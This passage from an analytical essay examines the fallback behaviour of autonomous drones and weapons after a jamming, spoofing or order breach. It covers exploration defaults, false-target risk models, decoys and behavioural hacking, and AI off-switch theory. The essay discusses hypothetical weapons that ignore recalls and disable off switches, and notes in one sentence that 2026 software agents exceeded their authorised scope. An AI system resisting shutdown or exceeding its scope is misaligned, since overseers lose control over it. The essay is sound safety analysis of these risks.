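US officials blamed a malfunction. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst and consultant to the drone's manufacturer, told Dawn that it was programmed to fly back to its base if it lost its link. He and an industry executive both thought its failure to return suggested a serious malfunction. But that failure is weak evidence for either a malfunction or false GPS signals, because a drone following false signals wouldn't have reached its real base either. Officials had a better argument that the control link was hard to jam because it was highly encrypted and went directly to a satellite. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent jamming, but a directional satellite link can make it more difficult.

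According to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), the RQ-170's lost-link procedure was to circle until the link returned, because wind and traffic made an unsupervised landing at base too risky. False GPS signals could therefore have moved the circle, but they wouldn't by themselves have made the drone land. Several US specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical problems.

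The malfunction theory also has a problem. Before Iran showed the drone, Thompson had told the Los Angeles Times, in *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*, that a malfunction would have left Iran with "a pile of wreckage". US officials couldn't explain how the drone had come down in one piece. The cause remains disputed, so the case shows a plausible method of attack but doesn't establish that anyone has used it successfully.

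There is no such doubt about the first step. Jamming in Ukraine breaks drone links every day, and designers there choose fallbacks knowing that the enemy will try to trigger them. Each type gives an enemy something different to exploit:

- A drone that returns home could reveal its launch site to anyone who follows it.
- A drone that circles stays in a small area, which makes it easier to shoot down.
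- A drone that lands or stops lets the enemy collect it, perhaps with its weapons and secret keys.
- A drone that destroys itself lets a jammer do the work of a missile.

Target lock removes the enemy's easiest defence, since jamming no longer stops the attack. But the enemy can still make the camera lose the target, perhaps by driving it behind a similar vehicle. And if the operator marks the wrong object, jamming meant to protect the target could prevent the operator from correcting the mistake.

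An enemy gains less from triggering a fallback if it can't tell how the drone will respond. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone made by the Estonian company KrattWorks that compares its camera's view with stored satellite images when it loses satellite navigation. Depending on the situation, its software can fly it home or keep it flying through the jammed area until satellite navigation returns. Both an enemy and the drone's own operator would find this harder to predict than a single fixed response.

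## Why would a designer let a machine explore when its orders fail?

Most fallbacks fix the machine's behavior in advance, so they work badly in situations their planners didn't expect. A designer might instead let the machine move around and use its sensors, because it could then recover some of what it has lost.

Lost radio contact is the simplest example. A drone that loses its link behind a hill might only need to climb for a minute or two to restore it. Over flat ground, a drone's radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of its height in metres, so climbing from 100 metres to 400 would extend the horizon from about 41 kilometres to 82.

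Movement can also help a drone find out where it is. The KrattWorks drone matches its camera view to stored images, a method that dates back at least to the Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons. The method won't work over a lake or an unbroken snowfield, so the drone has to keep flying until its camera picks up something distinctive. Unarmed drones are getting better at flying this way. SPRIND's *When Drones Decide on Their Own* (2026) describes a January 2026 trial in which 13 European teams demonstrated drones built to fly without satellite navigation or human control.

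A moving machine can also collect evidence about the attack. If jamming fades after three kilometres, it was probably local, and the stored orders may be fine. If the satellite position puts a drone ten kilometres from a bridge that its camera can see, someone may be spoofing the signal. Moving also takes the machine away from storms and anti-aircraft fire. A ground robot that halts may be captured, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't halt in flight.

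*Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection* (Collins, 2026) reports a similar view from Andreas Hellander of Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI software for drones. He says resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not from assuming more connectivity. Scaleout has a commercial interest in this view because it sells software for this purpose, but the daily jamming in Ukraine supports his premise.

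These are good reasons for a machine to look for something specific, such as a signal or a landmark, but much weaker reasons for it to roam without an end point.

### Three grades of exploration

| Grade | What the machine does | When it ends | What it might recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Stays where it is, or keeps circling, and records what its sensors detect | When the link returns or another fallback takes over | Signs of jamming or spoofing, and a record for the operators |
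| Bounded search | Moves within fixed limits to find a link or a position | On success, or at a limit of time, distance or fuel | Contact with the operators, or a reliable position |
| Open exploration | Keeps going to new places because its map of them is poor | When the fuel runs out or someone intervenes | A wider map, and whatever it happens to come across |

Scaleout has tested something like the observing grade for the Swedish Air Force. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes how the company degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in Uppsala that was running image recognition. The computer kept analysing images at full speed and stored its detections. When the connection returned, it sent a signal that it was still running, then critical alerts, then routine data. The computer was in a laboratory, so the test didn't involve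 any decision about where to go.

The limits on a search must still work after the breach. A timer is more reliable than a boundary, provided the intruder can't change it, because a boundary works only if the drone knows its position. In two minutes, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can cover only 3.3 kilometres, or 4.3 with a tailwind of 30 kilometres an hour. The drone can also keep its weapons disabled throughout the search, since it doesn't need them to find a radio signal.

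### How exploration becomes the default

Exploration is the normal behaviour of robots that map unknown places. In a common method called frontier exploration, the robot's software divides its map into small cells and marks each one as open, blocked or unknown. An open cell next to an unknown one is a frontier. The software scores each frontier, often by taking the amount of new space the robot could expect to see from there and subtracting a penalty for the travel needed to reach it. It sends the robot to the frontier with the highest score, updates the map with what the robot scans there, and repeats the process until no frontiers are left.

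The DARPA Subterranean Challenge tested such robots in places where radio hardly works. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the three-year, $82 million contest, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). Teams of robots had to find objects in underground courses, with few chances to report back. The winning team, CERBERUS, used walking and flying robots under a human supervisor who stayed outside. *CERBERUS* (2022), a paper on the earlier rounds, explains that the size, shape and materials of the tunnels made it hard to stay connected, so the walking robots dropped small radio relays along the way.

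Relays extend the network only a limited distance. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Frew and Heckman, 2021) describes how another team, MARBLE, let its robots continue past the edge of the network, exploring and locating objects by themselves. A later paper on the system, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (McGuire, Heckman and Humbert, 2023), calls the robots' software fully independent, which left the supervisor free to make a few important strategic decisions. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Czech and Canadian team, which also had to work with limited radio, came third in two of the rounds, ahead of every other team without DARPA funding.

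These teams expected to lose the link during the mission, and a robot that stopped at the edge of radio range would have left much of the course unsearched. Their choice is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the robots were unarmed, people had told them to explore, and tunnel walls limited where they could go. In open country, the frontier grows as the robot maps more ground, so the robot would run out of power long before it ran out of places to explore.

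The same behaviour could still end up in an armed machine by accident. Suppose a developer reuses navigation software that sends the machine to its assigned destination if it has one and otherwise to explore the best frontier. The second rule never applies under normal conditions. If a breach deletes the destination, the machine will start exploring, even though nobody chose exploration as the fallback.

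### When only the novelty reward is left

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar default. In this method, software learns by trial and error to earn a high total of a number called the reward. If rewards for the real task are rare, the software may never come across one, so developers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

*r = r_task + b × r_novelty*

Here *r* is the total reward, *r_task* measures progress on the assigned task, *r_novelty* measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and *b* is a positive number that sets the size of the novelty bonus. One simple novelty score is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to a place. The first visit scores 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

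Suppose a drone can either circle at its assigned holding point, which it has passed 100 times, or fly into a valley for the first time. Circling earns a task reward of 1 and the valley earns none. With *b* at 0.2, the totals are:

- circling: 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02
- the valley: 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The drone circles. If a breach then sets *r_task* to zero everywhere, circling scores 0.02 and the valley still scores 0.2, so the drone leaves for the valley. After a few visits the valley's score falls too, and another place scores higher.

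A smaller bonus wouldn't prevent this. With *r_task* gone, each plan's total is *b* times the novelty it collects, so reducing *b* shrinks every total by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. At *b* = 0.002, the valley still scores ten times as much as the holding point. And if the developers had discouraged the drone from leaving its permitted area by subtracting points from *r_task*, that deterrent would disappear too.

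The argument applies only if the novelty term is still active in deployment, and often it isn't. Developers commonly use the reward during training, then freeze the network and install it without any reward calculation, so a breach has no reward to blank out. Corrupted orders might still make such a network behave strangely, but the formula doesn't predict how.

The risk applies to a machine that keeps learning in flight or whose planner scores possible routes with a formula of this kind. The breach also has to blank the task reward, because an intruder who replaced it could send the drone to a chosen place instead. There is no public evidence that any fielded weapon works this way, and a fairly simple defence is for the software to treat a missing task reward as a fault rather than as a zero.

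### Should a machine that is unsure of its goal go and find out?

A designer could also build in exploration deliberately, reasoning that a machine with doubtful orders needs more information. Decision theory offers some support for this, since having free information and using it correctly can't worsen the machine's expected results. The opposing view is that such a machine should leave the decision to a human.

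*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives conditions under which deferring to a human is the better choice. In this kind of assistance game, a robot tries to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. The human can press the robot's off switch, and the robot can disable it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists the robot's options as acting, shutting itself down (worth zero), or waiting for the human to decide.

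Suppose that continuing a mission is worth 10 if the orders are right and −20 if they are wrong, and that there is an 80% chance they are right. These values are invented, but they show how the argument works:

- Continue: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Shut down: 0
- Defer to a human who always decides correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is better because the human stops the mission only when the mission is wrong. If the human makes the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than continuing is worth if *e* is below one third. This matches the 2016 paper's result that the robot has a reason to leave its switch alone provided the human is "not too irrational".

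*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In the example, a robot certain that its orders were right would value continuing at 10 and deferring at 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that the human errs, so it would never defer. Mission software normally loads a target list with no probability that it is wrong. After a breach, the software would therefore have no reason to defer, even if the intruder had supplied the list.

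Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe a hypothetical weapon that ignores a recall because the recall contradicts an order to "defend at all costs". They report no tests, but the logic is the same.

In all three off-switch papers, the human at the switch is by definition the person whose interests the robot serves. After a breach, it may be someone else. Let *q* be the chance that an impostor is answering, and assume the worst case, in which the impostor approves every harmful mission and stops every good one. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12*q*, the same as if *q* were the human's error rate.

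A designer can improve on this by letting anyone stop the mission but requiring proof of identity from anyone who approves it. If the proof is reliable, an impostor can only cause a shutdown, and the value becomes 8 − 8*q*.

| Chance of an impostor | Continue without asking | Defer to whoever answers | Let anyone stop it, but require proof to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
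| 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | −1 | 2 |

The value of 4 that makes ignoring everyone and carrying on look best in the bottom row assumes that the orders are still 80% likely to be right. A high chance of an impostor is a reason to doubt that. If the orders are less than two thirds likely to be right, continuing is worth less than zero and the machine should shut down. For an aircraft, zero is too high a value for shutting down, because landing could hand it to the enemy.

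An impostor is also more dangerous than a person who makes mistakes, because the impostor can choose when to mislead the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proposes studying repeated exchanges as a next step. In these, an impostor could send sensible commands until the machine's estimate of *q* fell, then send a harmful one.

If nobody answers, the machine can't defer, and the same numbers can justify a bounded search. With a 60% chance of reaching a genuine operator, searching, and shutting down if that fails, is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, minus any losses from the search, which is slightly better than continuing. However, a machine that looks for a radio signal may find the enemy's transmitter first, so proof of identity matters even more.

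The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since asking a human is also a way of gathering information. Whether exploring helps depends on what kind of information is missing. By flying around, a drone can learn where it is and whether someone is jamming it, but not which targets its commanders approved. So the case for exploring is strong after a lost link or spoofed navigation, but weak when the orders themselves are corrupt.

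### Weapons that already search

Some weapons already search for targets without a human steering them. Israel's Harpy, in service for decades, needs no link to its operators after launch. It flies to an area they chose beforehand, circles until its receiver picks up an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes.

AIN explains why a military might want more weapons of this kind. Without satellite links or a chain of radio relays, a long-range weapon can hit only targets whose coordinates are known in advance. One that can search an assigned area on its own can also attack moving targets. AIN adds that an army could make up for a 25% error rate by launching many of them. This accounts for the missed targets but not for whatever the weapons hit instead.

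A more recent example is Sweden's Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition, or ALMA, which Scaleout and BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated in January 2026. People set the mission's limits and pressed a start button. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds.

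Tom's Hardware reports that the mission needed no communication, while Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the link stayed up throughout and a pilot was on standby. Both can be true, since the software may not have used the link. The demonstration doesn't show what the drone would do if it lost its link, let alone if someone corrupted its orders.

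Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more detail about a flight in Arctic conditions at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate flight. The software looked for three types of military vehicle and ranked what it found with a weighted formula, so the drone could switch targets if a higher-scoring one appeared. If the camera lost the target, the drone flew to its last known position and searched for it. These are the developer's claims. If they are accurate, the formula is another weakness, because an intruder who changed its weights could redirect the drone without adding anything to its target list.

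The evidence on Russia's V2U drone is more mixed, and most of it comes from Ukraine. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports Ukrainian military intelligence's claim that the V2U finds and selects targets by itself. It probably navigates by comparing its camera view with stored terrain photos. The model that intelligence officers examined also had a mobile-phone modem for remote control.

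Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said in September 2025 that he had just examined a third captured V2U with no modem, and so no communications link, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026). An enemy has no link to jam or take control through, but the operators also have no way to call off an attack.

How well the V2U selects targets is uncertain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it as scanning for matches to stored images of tanks, rocket launchers and other valuable equipment. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that how well this works depends on how well its developers trained the software. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that Beskrestnov, in June 2026, described independent target selection as still in early combat testing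 on both sides. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems in the war typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

The best-documented Russian case involves a different drone, a Molniya that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on accounts from Ukrainian officers and from experts who examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software had chosen the exact target.

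Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that the drones had no antennas for remote control, though this alone would prove little, since a drone can follow a programmed route without one. Investigators also read unencrypted code from a recovered computer. Experts said the code was for recognising and attacking particular objects, including propane tanks. The newspaper reports that Russia is testing similar software on the V2U.

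Dubow (2026) says in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that this may be Russia's first such strike. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes further than the evidence, because people had apparently picked the petrol station. Some support comes from Russia's Deputy Defence Minister Yevkurov, who said in August 2026 that Russia was paying particular attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026).

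In each of these cases, people chose the area and the kinds of target before launch, and the weapon moved around to carry out that choice. This is assigned target search. A weapon that explores after a breach can't rely on any such choice, and it moves to gain information. The two might look identical from the ground, since in both cases a drone circles and scans.

A breach can also make a weapon search for targets nobody assigned. If the breach deletes the stored target images, the result depends on how the software handles an empty list. Some software treats it as "match nothing", so the weapon finds no targets, while other software treats it as "no restriction", so everything the camera recognises is a possible target.

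## Why is exploration dangerous near combat?

A drone that explores with its weapons live passes more vehicles and people than one that flies straight home, and its software could mistake any of them for a target. The risk depends on how much ground its sensors cover, how many objects are in that area, and how often the software misidentifies one.

Some invented figures show how these combine. A drone flies at 20 metres per second, and its camera covers a strip of ground 200 metres wide. In 30 minutes of exploring, it travels 36 kilometres and scans 7.2 square kilometres. Each square kilometre contains five vehicles that aren't valid targets, and the software misidentifies 1% of them:

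*expected false targets = 7.2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.36*

*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 30%*

The second line is the standard (Poisson) formula for events that happen randomly and independently. The table shows its results for some alternatives.

| What the drone does | Ground scanned (sq km) | Non-target vehicles seen | Chance of at least one false target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores a busy area for 30 minutes | 7.2 | 36 | 30% |
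| Searches a busy area for 2 minutes | 0.48 | 2.4 | 2% |
| Returns 10 km over a busy area | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| Returns 10 km along a quiet corridor | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| Explores nearly empty country for 30 minutes | 7.2 | 0.36 | 0.4% |

Exploring the busy area is about 30 times as risky as returning along the quiet corridor. Most of this comes from the traffic, which is ten times as heavy, and the rest from the extra ground covered. Exploring empty country is safer than either return flight, but frontier exploration picks routes for the new ground they reveal, regardless of traffic. Planners who know the roads can choose a quiet return corridor before launch. A two-minute search for a radio signal adds fairly little risk.

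### What models of search munitions add

Military engineers have used this calculation for decades. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) applies it to munitions that search an area on their own and can attack only once. Jacques multiplies the density of non-targets by the chance of misidentifying one to get a "false target attack rate", which is 0.05 per square kilometre in the busy area above. For a munition searching 50 square kilometres for a single target, he found that the chance of success starts to fall rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01. If the munition has an 80% chance of recognising the target and an 80% chance of then destroying it, his formula gives about 50% success at a rate of 0.01 and 23% at 0.05. In most of the additional failures, the munition has already attacked a non-target.

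Jacques points out that the rate of false attacks depends on the place as well as the software. Looking for a missile launcher in the desert produces far fewer false attacks than looking for a command van around a motorway junction. If a weapon leaves the area its planners had in mind, its test results may therefore no longer indicate how often it will attack the wrong thing.

Designers can make the software more selective, but it then misses more real targets. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates this trade-off for a munition searching for one target among an average of 25 false ones. The munition's best chance of hitting the target was 53.5%, at a setting that also gave it a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% reduced the chance of hitting the target to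 48.3%.

That example assumes a real target is present, and a munition that hits it can't attack anything else. An exploring weapon may be far from any real target. Without the target, the same formula gives a 47% chance of a false attack at the first setting.

The limit on false attacks is also a value that a designer or mission planner sets, so a breach could change it. Kish and colleagues found that, without a limit, the best strategy is for the munition to become less selective as the flight goes on, until it attacks anything it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, studied the same problem and also aimed to maximise the chance of attacking the real target. The tactic would be the wrong rule for a weapon with doubtful orders, though it makes sense if the main concern is wasting a munition.

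### How much an arming block helps

Designers can reduce the danger with an arming block, a device or program that prevents the weapon from firing. Suppose the block fails on one sortie in 1,000, and that its failures have nothing to do with the breach. The chance that an exploring drone attacks a false target is then:

*0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0003, or 0.03%*

That is about a thirtieth of the risk of flying home along the quiet corridor without a block, which is a good reason to let a drone explore if its weapons are reliably off.

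But if the breach has disabled the block, the chance is 30% again. Even if only one breach in ten disabled it, the average chance would be about 3%, or 100 times the figure calculated from the block's reliability alone. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event defeats several protections that seemed independent. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut its mains power, and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators.

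The block limits harm from false alarms much better than harm from real breaches, because a false alarm involves no intruder who could disable it. In the earlier illustration, a detector produced 999 false alarms and 95 real ones. If every alarm sent a drone without a block to explore the busy area for 30 minutes, about 330 drones would find a false target, 300 of them because of false alarms. With a block that is disabled in one of every ten real breaches, the total would fall to about three, nearly all from real breaches.

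### Leaving the approved area and time

A weapon can cause an accident even if it identifies its target correctly. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines accidents to include harm at a time or place that nobody intended. If an exploring weapon destroyed an enemy tank an hour after a ceasefire, that would be an accident under this definition.

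Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, a US missile that also attacks radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so its operator can consider whether that radar is in a town. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, and its operator can judge only the general area. If the same fault made both weapons mistake civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would have more time and space to find such an object. In two and a half hours of exploring, the invented drone would cover 36 square kilometres and have an 83% chance of finding at least one false target.

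After a breach, an exploring weapon may enter an area that no operator has assessed. It may also make more errors there, because recognition software becomes less accurate when conditions differ from its training data. Colijn and Podar give the example of a change in military uniforms during a war.

Under precept DSP-14 of the Department of Defense guide, a weapon with unexpected communications trouble should engage only targets that a human has already selected, and its permission to attack them should expire after a suitable time. After a critical fault that could affect the safety of an attack, it should not select or engage any targets by itself. Exploring with live weapons would therefore go against the guide's advice, even if it broke no legal limits on area or time.

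In 2026, some software agents exceeded their authorised scope while seeking information. The analogy to autonomous weapons is loose, because these agents operated on computer networks and carried no weapons.

### Movements that look like an attack

Other forces can see an armed drone turn towards them as it explores, but they can't see its orders. They may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. If the drone crosses a border during a crisis, the other government has to decide whether the crossing was deliberate.

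Scharre worries about armed autonomous drones on patrol before a war has started. If one attacked a legitimate military target when its commanders intended no attack, software would in effect have started the fighting. A drone that explores after a breach could create the same danger even if no one had sent it on patrol.

There seems to be no documented case of an exploring drone setting off a border clash. The nearest cases are the Reaper that approached Tajikistan in 2009 and the Russian Okhotnik that flew over the front line in 2024. They show that a large armed drone can reach a border or front line after its operators lose control, but neither drone was exploring.

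An explanation might not calm the other side. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre notes that they would have had little reason to believe a denial, because the United States would have denied a real attack too. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. A government whose drone has crossed a border would also have trouble being believed, though the stakes would be much lower.

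The drone can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with comparing a weapon that ignores commands to a guard dog gone mad. Forces on both sides have to keep away from such a weapon, so it can act much like an accidental minefield, over a wider area.

### Capture of the machine and its data

The Department of Defense guide advises designers to plan for safe recovery partly because unauthorised people could reuse a captured machine or obtain sensitive information from it. Exploring makes capture more likely, because a drone that flies 36 kilometres with no planned destination may run out of power over enemy territory. By then it will have collected images and maps, which may include the positions of friendly troops.

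If an enemy captures an exploring drone, losing its cryptographic keys may matter more than losing the aircraft. If a group of drones shares one secret key, the enemy could use it to send convincing orders to the rest. The drone could erase the key before exploring, but then it couldn't verify a genuine operator who made contact later. Public-key signatures largely avoid this problem because the drone needs to carry only a public key, which can verify orders but can't sign them.

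### An enemy who arranges what the drone finds

Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for tricking a machine by exploiting its predictable behaviour. A drone that always flies to the largest unmapped area nearby is fairly predictable. An enemy could jam its link to make it start exploring, then place decoys in its path, perhaps beside a clinic or the drone's own forces. Three decoys that each have a 50% chance of fooling the software would give an 88% chance of at least one false target. The encounter model's 1% error rate applies only if nobody is trying to cause errors.

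A decoy might not look like a weapon to a person. Scharre describes a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image-recognition software identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The study used digital images and older software, so it is only indirect evidence about a moving drone's camera.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* explains why autonomy can make an attacker's job easier. An attacker has to replicate the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft to take it over, but only has to change the high-level instructions of an autonomous one, which then carries them out itself. If the aircraft explores by default, an attacker may be able to direct it without changing its instructions, by jamming its link and arranging what it sees.

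### Many machines exploring at once

Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same error in the same way, but identical weapons may well do so. One powerful jammer could make 20 drones start exploring within seconds. The encounter model predicts about six false attacks if each drone explores a separate busy area with live weapons and can attack once, compared with 0.2 if all 20 fly home along quiet corridors.

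Drones could check each other's identifications. In one of Jacques's examples, with a false target attack rate of 0.05, requiring a second munition to confirm each target raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. An Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, also found that such cooperation significantly reduces the effective rate of false attacks.

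The calculation treats the two munitions' errors as independent, but Jacques explains that they won't be, because some types of non-target are easier to misidentify than others. Suppose 60% of non-targets are of a type that the software misidentifies 5% of the time, 10% are of a type it misidentifies 10% of the time, and 30% are of a type it misidentifies 20% of the time. The average error rate is 10%. But an object that one munition has misidentified probably belongs to a confusing type, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%. Two munitions that approach from the same direction may agree even more often. Confirmation also needs a radio link between them, which the enemy may have jammed or breached.

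### Accidents that nobody planned for

UNIDIR and Scharre both draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults combine in ways nobody predicted, and tight coupling means that a problem in one part immediately affects others, leaving people little time to intervene.

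On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Army commanders then kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery detected a missile that didn't exist, probably because of radio interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode, in which "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile hit that aircraft.

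An exploring weapon could suffer a similar combination of faults. Its operators might have left it in the automatic firing mode used for its previous task. If the link then fails and the software starts exploring, the weapon could come across a convoy it would have missed on its original route. Each setting may have passed its own test, but the testers may never have tried them together. Defense One points out that the Patriot operators at least had physical access to their system and could shut it down, which nobody could do with a drone in flight.

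The theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, which seriously limits its use in choosing a fallback. Returning home can also involve unexpected interactions, as the Reaper crash in Japan showed. The number of encounters is a better reason to think exploring is worse. Patriots engaged only 11 targets in that war, including the two friendly aircraft, but the system had far more opportunities to make a mistake. There were 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, and a Defense Science Board task force estimated that the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. At that scale, even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

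### Does the danger apply to an unarmed scout?

An unarmed scout can't attack, but it may send target locations to weapons that can. Jacques's formula also gives the expected number of false reports from a sensor that doesn't attack. In the busy area, that is again 0.36 in half an hour. A single-use munition can make only one false attack, but a scout keeps reporting, so it would average 1.8 false reports over two and a half hours.

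| Route to harm | How it applies to an unarmed scout |
|---|---|
| Misidentified people and objects | Each false report could lead another weapon to attack |
| Leaving the approved area and time | The scout can't attack there, but its reports may draw in weapons that can |
| Movements that look like an attack | Forces on the ground may be unable to tell that it is unarmed |
| Capture | The enemy gains no weapon, but does gain the images and possibly the keys |
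| An enemy's decoys | A decoy can fool the scout, and false navigation signals can attach the wrong location to a correct identification |
| Many machines at once | Several scouts that report the same decoy may seem to confirm one another |

A human who checks the reports can catch some errors, but may trust the software too much. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado needed a human's approval to fire, but the system mistook the aircraft for a missile and its operator accepted the identification. An Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

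Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that starts tracking aid convoys because it interprets their movements as suspicious. An arming block on the drone would not protect the convoys if another weapon acted on its report. The equivalent safeguard for a surveillance drone would be software that stops sending targets after a suspected breach, or marks them as unverified so that no weapon can act on them automatically.

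### Learning during the flight

An exploring machine gathers new data, and some software changes its behaviour in response. Under Precept DSP-13 in the Department of Defense guide, newly learned behaviour should not affect a machine's safety functions until people have validated it. The machine may store what it has learned for later analysis. In one of the guide's examples, engineers mount sensors on a crewed vehicle to collect data for a future unmanned vehicle's pedestrian-detection system.

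Under the precept, an exploring drone could record where the radio signal was strongest, but it could not use an hour of observations to decide that an area contains no civilians or that a new kind of truck is a valid target. Validating such conclusions requires analysis and testing, which nobody can do properly during a flight that has already gone wrong.

The guide also recommends putting fixed, testable limits on anything the machine learns. The software should reject any prediction outside the range in which the model is reliable, and can ask a human to decide. After a breach there may be no trustworthy human to ask, so the weapon would have to treat silence as a refusal. An intruder could also widen the limits, because they are stored as data.

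DSP-13 deals with only part of the problem. The drone in the encounter model learned nothing during its flight, so its error rate stayed at 1%, but it still had a 30% chance of finding a false target.

### Can research on safe exploration solve the problem?

In reinforcement learning, "safe exploration" means keeping some measure of harm below a limit while the software learns. Researchers have made considerable progress on this in the past two years, including tests on real robots.

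Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the machine a cautious fallback behaviour. Before each action, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the fallback:

*if cost so far + pessimistic forecast < limit, take the action; otherwise, use the fallback*

If the limit is 10 and the total so far is 6, the machine continues when the forecast is 3 more and uses the fallback when it is 5 more. Wendl and colleagues prove that this method keeps the total within the limit with high probability, assuming among other things that the fallback is safe.

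Suppose an intruder changes the limit to 100. The machine then keeps exploring when the forecast is 5, or even 50. It also keeps exploring if the intruder makes the cost always read zero. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it now guarantees the limit the intruder set.

Other methods have the same weakness. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test each proposed behaviour on several plausible models of how the machine moves, and allow it only if it stays within the safety limit in all of them. They acknowledge that nobody can certify any behaviour as safe without prior knowledge. Their guarantee needs a known bound on the initial model's errors and at least one behaviour that is safe from the start. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every exploratory behaviour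 will satisfy the constraints with a probability of at least 1 − *Tδ*, where *T* is the number of learning steps and *δ* is the allowed chance of failure at each. With 1,000 steps and a *δ* of one in 100,000, that is 99%. This guarantee also depends on several assumptions.

Applying this work to weapons raises two further difficulties. The first two methods limit the expected cost, which is an average over possible runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. Exceeding it may be acceptable when the cost is wear on a robot's joints, but much less so when it is an attack on a bus. The methods also learn over repeated episodes with a fresh start each time, whereas a drone over a battlefield has only one flight.

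Losing the task doesn't by itself make exploration unsafe. Wendl and colleagues describe ActSafe, a 2025 method that explores without any task reward and still has a safety guarantee. If a breach deleted a machine's mission but left its cost measure, limit and model intact, such a method could in principle still work.

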